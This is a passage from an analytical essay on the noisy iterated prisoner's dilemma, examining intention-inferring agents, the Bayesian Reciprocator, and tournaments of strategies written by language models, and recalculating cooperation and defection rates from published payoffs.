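The agent doesn't calculate k*. It updates its estimates every round and uses h to look ahead, whereas h in the formula counts past rounds. The formula is a possible explanation of the agent's behaviour, and the experiments have to test whether it is a good one.

### Results with three partners

Mahadew and Shock had each agent play against a copy of itself, against tit-for-tat and against win-stay lose-shift, with ε ranging from 0 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05. They ran every combination with 30 random seeds and 5,000 rounds per run.

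Against tit-for-tat, the inferring agent had a steady advantage that disappeared only at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.1, it reached mutual cooperation in about 70% of rounds, close to the maximum of about 74% that any player could expect with tit-for-tat at that noise level. The maximum is no higher because tit-for-tat answers each of the player's accidental defections with a deliberate one.

The benefit in points was much smaller. In the shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to tune the agents, the chosen version of each agent averaged 2.57 points a round against tit-for-tat at ε = 0.1. At the other noise levels up to 0.25, their averages differed by at most 0.04 points.

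In self-play, the inferring agents reached mutual cooperation in about 80% of rounds at ε = 0.05, 60% at 0.10 and 25% at 0.15. Cooperation among the realised-action agents declined more gradually, and they outscored the inferring agents at 0.15. These figures are averages across pairs, and near the noise level where cooperation collapsed, some pairs kept cooperating while others mostly defected. In tuning runs of 1,000 rounds with the same settings, the rates were 82%, 74% and 37%. The lower rates in the longer games suggest that some pairs stopped cooperating after round 1,000, although there were only five tuning runs at each noise level.

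Both agents scored well against win-stay lose-shift by exploiting it instead of cooperating. The inferring agent scored slightly lower because it expected cooperation and so took longer to start exploiting.

Mahadew and Shock also tested the two agents in the stag hunt, where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, because mutual cooperation earns a player 4 points and defecting against a cooperator earns 3. The agents performed about equally well. A player has less need to know whether its partner defected deliberately when the partner has nothing to gain from exploiting it.

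### How accurate inference can end in collapse

Suppose two inferring agents, A and B, are cooperating at ε = 0.15, and both have p = 0.761.

1. Noise turns A's cooperation into defection.
2. B calculates a 36% chance that the defection was an accident, so it retaliates.
3. A sees B's defection and concludes that B probably meant it, which is correct. A then defects on purpose.
4. Both agents record intended defections and lower their estimates of p. Each is then less likely to forgive the next accident.

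Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse to accurate inference. This fits step 3 onward, because the defections are deliberate by then. But B's judgement in step 2 was wrong, though reasonable given what B had learned, and B's retaliation then gave A a reason to become hostile.

Tit-for-tat would also retaliate in step 2, but it has no estimate of p to lower. Its rule stays the same regardless of how many defections occur, so an agent that returns to cooperation gets the same response as before.

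Part of the problem is what the agents can represent. A sees both realised actions, so it knows that its cooperation flipped and could predict B's retaliation. But its table sorts B's choices by what the two players intended, and both had intended to cooperate. A therefore records a justified retaliation as an unprovoked defection. For the same reason, an agent facing a tit-for-tat partner at ε = 0.1 would learn that the partner cooperates 90% of the time after both intended to cooperate, although tit-for-tat always cooperates after seeing cooperation. A contrite player in A's position would accept the retaliation and cooperate. To do this by inference, an agent would have to estimate intentions and also track what its partner saw, and neither of the two agents does both.

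Different starting assumptions can prevent the collapse. Mahadew and Shock's main agents began with no view about how the partner would respond. When agents instead started out expecting reciprocity, mutual cooperation at ε = 0.15 was 71%, compared with 26% for agents without that expectation in the same test. The maximum at that noise level is 72%, so the agents that expected reciprocity must have chosen to cooperate almost all the time. Both groups used the same inference method under the same noise, so accurate inference on both sides doesn't make collapse inevitable.

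Learning more slowly also helps. In the tuning runs at ε = 0.05, inferring agents with h = 5 reached mutual cooperation in 16% of rounds when they updated their model of the partner every 5 rounds, and in 82% when they updated it every 50 rounds. The rates for realised-action agents were 16% and 62%. At this noise level, the speed of learning mattered more than whether the agents inferred intentions. DBS is also slow to revise its model of the other player, and Au and Nau report that most of their DBS programs cooperated with each other in the tournament.

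### What the comparison leaves open

Mahadew and Shock told the inferring agent the true value of ε but didn't tell the realised-action agent, which gave the inferring agent an advantage separate from its reasoning. They argue that an agent with no concept of intentions couldn't use ε. But they note that a realised-action agent recovers much of the advantage if its starting assumptions reflect the noise, although this biases what it learns. They leave a full comparison with such an agent to future work.

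Outside a simulation, an agent would usually have to estimate ε. If an agent with p = 0.907 assumed that ε was 0.05 when it was actually 0.1, it would put the chance that a defection was accidental at 34% instead of 52%, and would retaliate when it should have forgiven.

Mahadew and Shock also tuned each agent separately, choosing the settings that gave it the highest average score. In self-play this probably matters little, because the inferring agent still reached mutual cooperation more often at ε = 0.1 when both agents had the same settings. Against tit-for-tat, which agent looked better could depend on the settings. With h = 3 and revisions every 5 rounds, the inferring agent led by 63% to 57%, but with revisions every 10 rounds it trailed by 63% to 67%. Each of these figures comes from only five runs, so the main experiment is better evidence, but the advantage there is probably small.

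The contrast between self-play and tit-for-tat may also be weaker than it sounds. Mahadew and Shock write that the sharp drop is "entirely absent against fixed opponents". But in the tuning runs, the inferring agent's mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat fell from 63% at ε = 0.10 to 38% at 0.15. Always choosing to cooperate would have limited the fall to about 11 percentage points.

### Predicted and observed cooperation

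Mahadew and Shock report that p⁵ closely matches the observed rate of cooperation in self-play. They caution that three points can't establish the relationship, since many other formulas would also fall as noise rises. They also measured p in the same runs where it is supposed to predict cooperation.

More seriously, the prediction and the observed rate measure different things. The prediction, p⁵, is the chance that a partner keeps intending to cooperate for five rounds, while the observed rate is the share of rounds in which both realised actions were cooperation. The tuning results confirm that the rate counts realised actions. Agents that planned only one round ahead almost always chose to defect against tit-for-tat, so their rate of intended mutual cooperation was close to zero. Yet their reported rate rose from 2% at ε = 0.10 to about 10% at ε = 0.25, as flips alone would produce.

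Realised mutual cooperation has a ceiling of (1 − ε)², so the observed rates imply higher rates of intended mutual cooperation:

| ε | Predicted (p⁵) | Observed, realised | Ceiling | Implied, intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88–0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.71–0.74 |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.21–0.33 |

The top of each implied range is the value if both players chose to defect whenever they didn't both choose to cooperate. The bottom is the value if exactly one chose to defect. At ε = 0.05 and 0.10, the whole range lies about 10 percentage points above the prediction. The prediction could be right only at 0.15. The close match therefore comes from comparing a probability about intentions with a rate that noise has already lowered.

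In the tuning runs at ε = 0.1, inferring agents that revised their inferences every 50 rounds reached mutual cooperation in 74% of rounds, whether their planning horizon h was 3, 5 or 10. If cooperation equalled pʰ, with p = 0.907, the rates would be 75%, 61% and 38%. To get 74% at h = 10, p would have to be 0.97. So pʰ doesn't explain how much the agents cooperate, although the collapse in self-play is a real result.

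### Inferring what a partner values

Mutual inference works better in the design from *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent infers what its partner values instead of learning how the partner responds to each situation. This agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, adds its partner's payoff to its own, weighted by its belief that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. Suppose it can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3. With a belief of b, it values giving at 3b − 1, so it gives when b is above one third. It starts with b at one half, so it gives at first.

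The agents see only realised actions and account for the error rate. They also consider what the partner believed about them. If Alice refuses to help Bob after he refused to help her, Bob recognises that she may be reciprocating. Without that history, the same refusal would make her look selfish. Mahadew and Shock's agents can't recognise reciprocation in this way when the original refusal was an accident.

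Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agents in simulated populations where successful strategies spread. The Bayesian Reciprocator sustained cooperation over a wider range of noise levels than earlier strategies, and it outcompeted standard strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its success could come from reasoning about the partner's beliefs, from starting out fairly trusting, or from placing some value on the partner's payoff. Adding these features one at a time to Mahadew and Shock's agents, at ε = 0.15, would help show which prevents the collapse.

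## Reading the results of language-model tournaments

Tournament papers often publish average payoffs but not what the players chose. Readers who know the flip probability can still estimate how often the players chose to cooperate. One example is the study by Willis and colleagues, in which language models wrote whole strategies instead of choosing one action at a time.

The study dates from January 2025 and covers ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores don't describe current models, but two studies from 2026 use the same method.

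### How the tournaments work

The researchers asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three prompts. The Default prompt described the game directly. The Refine prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its Default strategy. The Prose prompt presented the game as a real-world situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols.

For each model and prompt, all 75 strategies played each other in 1,000-round matches with the usual payoffs. In the noisy version, each action had an independent 10% chance of flipping.

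The researchers then simulated evolving populations with a method called a Moran process:

1. Start with 12 players. In a balanced population, four are aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral.
2. Have every player play every other. For each match, a player draws one of the 25 strategies with its attitude at random.
3. Copy one player, giving those with higher total scores a better chance, and let the copy replace a player picked at random.
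4. Repeat from step 2 until all 12 players have the same attitude.

The researchers ran this 100 times for each condition and counted how often each attitude took over. If all three attitudes performed equally well, each would take over about a third of the balanced populations.

### What the noisy payoffs imply

With the Default prompt and no noise, pairs of cooperative strategies from either model earned almost exactly 3 points a round each. With noise, they earned less than the 2.89 that two players who always chose to cooperate would average:

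| | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Points a round with noise | 2.62 | 2.07 |
| Loss from 3 points | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Part caused by flips alone | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Part caused by choosing to defect | 0.27 | 0.82 |

ChatGPT-4o's strategies did about as well as a pair of win-stay lose-shift players, who average 2.60. Claude's strategies did worse than a pair of tit-for-tat players, who average 2.25, even though Willis and colleagues describe the cooperative strategies as broadly following tit-for-tat.

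This may be because Claude's strategies often compared their total score with their opponent's. A single accidental defection puts one player 5 points ahead, and a strategy designed to avoid falling behind might keep defecting to catch up. The strategies are published, so anyone could check this by reading the code.

The average could also combine very different matches. If 51% of Claude's pairs had ended in permanent defection and the rest had always chosen to cooperate, the average would again be 2.07. Publishing the payoff of each pair would show whether most strategies were fragile or only some.

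Attributing the last row of the table to retaliation after flips would be safe only if the same strategies had played with and without noise. Willis and colleagues don't specify whether they did, and both of the 2026 studies used separate "noise-aware" strategies for the noisy matches. A strategy written for a noisy game might defect for reasons unrelated to any earlier flip.

### How often both players defected

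Willis and colleagues take Claude's payoff of around 2 as a sign that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. That would follow if every round ended in either mutual cooperation, worth 3 points each, or mutual defection, worth 1. But in some rounds only one player defects, and those rounds also lower the average.

Let d be the share of rounds in which both players defected, and s the share in which their realised actions differed. When the actions differ, one player gets 5 points and the other gets 0, for an average of 2.5. The average payoff is therefore

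3(1 − s − d) + 2.5s + d = 3 − 0.5s − 2d.

Setting this equal to 2.07 gives

d = 0.465 − 0.25s.

Noise puts a lower limit on s. If both players choose the same action, their realised actions differ when noise flips exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If they choose different actions, that probability is 0.82. So s is at least 0.18 on average, and d is at most 0.465 − 0.045 = 0.42.

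Mutual defection is least common when s is as large as possible. If no round had ended in mutual cooperation, s would be 1 − d, and solving for d gives about 29%. Noise raises this minimum slightly because it produces some mutual cooperation whatever the players choose. The pair with the least mutual defection would choose different actions in 70% of rounds and both choose to defect in the other 30%, which gives 31% mutual defection after noise.

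Mutual defection therefore occurred in about 31–42% of rounds. The same method gives ranges for what the players chose:

| | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected (realised) | 6–15% | 31–42% |
| Both chose to defect | 0–17% | 30–51% |
| Intended cooperation rate | 72–83% | 35–49% |

Claude's strategies could both have chosen to defect in half of all rounds only if they nearly always chose the same action. Even then, noise would have prevented mutual defection in many of those rounds.

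These ranges are wide because different mixtures of outcomes can have the same average payoff. Chance has little effect on them, because the averages cover 300 pairs of strategies and about six million rounds. Publishing the realised cooperation rate, q, would remove the ambiguity. For Claude, q = 0.535 − 0.25s, so a reader who knew q could calculate both s and d. If q were 45%, for example, the actions would have differed in 34% of rounds, and both players would have defected in 38%.

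The Refine prompt gave similar results to the Default prompt, with cooperative pairs earning 2.61 for ChatGPT-4o and 2.05 for Claude. With the Prose prompt, they earned 2.74 and 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude understood accidental defections better when the prompt described a real-world situation.

The Prose strategies also had less to lose, because they earned only 2.82 (ChatGPT-4o) and 2.64 (Claude) without noise. If their choices had stayed the same, flips alone would have lowered these payoffs to 2.72–2.75 and 2.54–2.60. With noise, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned 2.74, which is within the expected range, and Claude's earned 2.51, just below it, so there is little sign that noise made the Prose strategies defect more among themselves. By contrast, Claude's Default strategies earned about 0.81 less than they would have from flips alone.

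### Results for newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) extended the study to two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and increased the number of evolutionary runs per condition from 100 to 500. In balanced populations, noise made aggressive takeovers more common for all twelve combinations of model and prompt. The increases ranged from 5 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Refine prompt to 23 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Prose prompt.

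An August follow-up, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, found the same direction in all twelve combinations for four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Averaging each study's results over its models and prompts gives:

| Study | Aggressive takeovers without noise | With noise | Combinations in which noise raised the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 13% | 23% | 6 of 6 |
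| May 2026 | 13% | 29% | 12 of 12 |
| August 2026 | 13% | 35% | 12 of 12 |

Noise helped aggressive players about as consistently as it could have. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because noise usually reduced these players' disadvantage without giving them an advantage. They still took over less than a third of the noisy populations in nine of the twelve combinations in the May study, but in only five in the August study.

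The 500 runs also reduce only chance variation in the evolutionary process. Each model wrote one set of strategies per condition, and a new set might behave differently, so Zúñiga Bolívar limits the May conclusions to the strategies tested.

The May study also tested whether noise affects newer models less. It measured how far noise reduced the share of populations in which the cooperative attitude took over. This share fell by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference was only about 0.9 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.4), mainly because the older study had only 100 runs per condition, so Zúñiga Bolívar rightly doesn't claim an improvement. For OpenAI's models, the fall grew from 6 points for ChatGPT-4o to 15 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

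Even the apparent gain for Claude depends on the measure. Noise raised the share of aggressive takeovers by an average of 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the newer model look less robust, though this difference could also easily be chance. Aggressive takeovers are probably the better measure, because the cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly that it matters little which of them wins.

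### Why noise helps aggressive strategies

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression. Without noise, a player who breaks a run of mutual cooperation must have meant to do so. With noise, the defection might be an accident, which weakens the case for retaliating and lets an aggressive player defect occasionally without being punished.

Another explanation is that cooperative strategies lose their advantage by retaliating against each other after accidents. In the May study, Zúñiga Bolívar similarly argues that strategies like tit-for-tat rely on clear signals of cooperation and should remain sensitive to noise no matter how capable the model that wrote them.

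Retaliation can produce the effect without any concealment. Suppose every cooperative and neutral player uses grim trigger, which defects for good after any defection it sees, and every aggressive player always defects. Without noise, the grim-trigger players earn 3 points a round with each other and almost always take over. At ε = 0.1, everyone soon defects for good, so all the players score about the same and aggressive players take over about a third of the populations.

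Willis and colleagues published payoffs that allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. In a balanced population, each cooperative player meets four aggressive, three cooperative and four neutral players, and weighting the payoffs by these numbers gives its average score. Subtracting an aggressive player's average score, calculated similarly, gives the cooperative player's lead.

If noise hides aggression, the lead should shrink because of matches involving aggressive players. If cooperative strategies retaliate after accidents, it should shrink because of cooperative players' matches with each other and with neutral players.

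| Model and prompt | Lead without noise | Lead with noise | Change from matches without aggressive players | Change from matches with aggressive players | Aggressive takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.26 | +0.14 | 14% → 16% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.25 | +0.04 | 19% → 28% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 13% → 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.59 | 0.00 | 4% → 15% |
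| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 0.47 | 0.02 | −0.41 | −0.03 | 16% → 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.21 | 14% → 17% |

With the Default and Refine prompts, nearly all of the damage came from matches without aggressive players. Flips alone account for at most about 0.07 of each fall in that column, so most of each fall came from cooperative and neutral strategies choosing to defect against each other. For ChatGPT-4o, the results of matches with aggressive players shifted slightly in the cooperative players' favour. This is fairly strong evidence against concealment as the main cause in these four cases.

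With the Prose prompt, about two-thirds of the fall came from matches with aggressive players, so concealment is more plausible. Payoffs also provide evidence about what players intended. When two players meet, their scores differ only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects, so the difference between their average payoffs is five times the difference between their realised cooperation rates. Dividing the payoff difference by 5, and then by 0.8 to remove the effect of flips, gives the difference between their intended rates.

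With ChatGPT-4o's Prose strategies, the cooperative player chose to cooperate more often than its aggressive opponent, by about 4 percentage points without noise and 11 with noise. The gap would widen in this way if noise concealed defections. But it would also widen, from almost zero to 10 percentage points, if tit-for-tat faced a player who always defects, because tit-for-tat copies accidental cooperation. The defector's payoff would rise from about 1 to 1.60 points a round, even though tit-for-tat never overlooks a defection.

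For Claude's Prose strategies, the same difference rose only slightly, from about 4 points to 6. More than half of the aggressive players' gain came from matches against each other, where their average rose from 1.64 to 2.19. Flipped actions alone would have raised it only to about 1.8, so the aggressive strategies must have chosen to cooperate more. If the model wrote new strategies for the noisy game, the simplest explanation may be that the new aggressive strategies were less aggressive than the old ones.

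These leads describe only the starting population and change as the mix of players changes. They also don't fully predict the outcome. Claude's lead almost vanished with both Refine and Prose, but aggressive players took over in 37% of the noisy populations in one case and 17% in the other. With 100 runs per condition, chance could explain part of that gap, but probably not all.

### What to log

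The published payoffs can't settle the question for the Prose strategies, because they don't show which defections were deliberate. A log of both players' intended and realised actions would provide several better measures:

| Quantity | If noise hides aggression | If cooperative strategies retaliate after accidents |
|---|---|---|
| How often a cooperative strategy still cooperates after an aggressive partner's first deliberate defection | More often than without noise | About as often as without noise |
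| What an aggressive strategy gains in total from a deliberate defection | More than without noise | No more than without noise |
| Deliberate defections caused by each flip between two cooperative strategies | Few | Many |

To measure the gain in the second row, the evaluator can replay the match with that one defection changed to cooperation and all the random draws kept the same, then compare the aggressive player's total scores in the original and the replay. The third row needs a similar replay with one flip removed. Both replays are practical because the strategies are programs.

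The log should also record which set of strategies each player used. A fixed program responds to a given history the same way whether or not the match is noisy, so noise can't make it more forgiving. But a language model that knows about the noise can write a more forgiving program. Giving the ordinary and noise-aware strategies identical histories would show whether the model did this. Running each set with and without flips would separate the effect of the new strategies from that of the noise.

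Evaluators could then run the evolutionary stage with noise in only some matches. If aggressive takeovers become more common when noise affects only matches without aggressive players, retaliation after accidents must be responsible. If they become more common when noise affects only matches with aggressive players, the cause could be concealment or strategies that copy accidental cooperation. Letting the strategies see intended actions would be less useful for telling these explanations apart, because it would remove both the concealment and the mistaken retaliation.

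Both 2026 papers report head-to-head payoffs only for matches without noise, so readers can't repeat the calculation of leads from the papers alone. In the most striking case, Qwen3-Max with the Default prompt, noise raised aggressive takeovers from 1% to 44%. Zúñiga Bolívar has released the strategies and the simulation code, so other researchers could add the logging and rerun the matches without prompting the models again.
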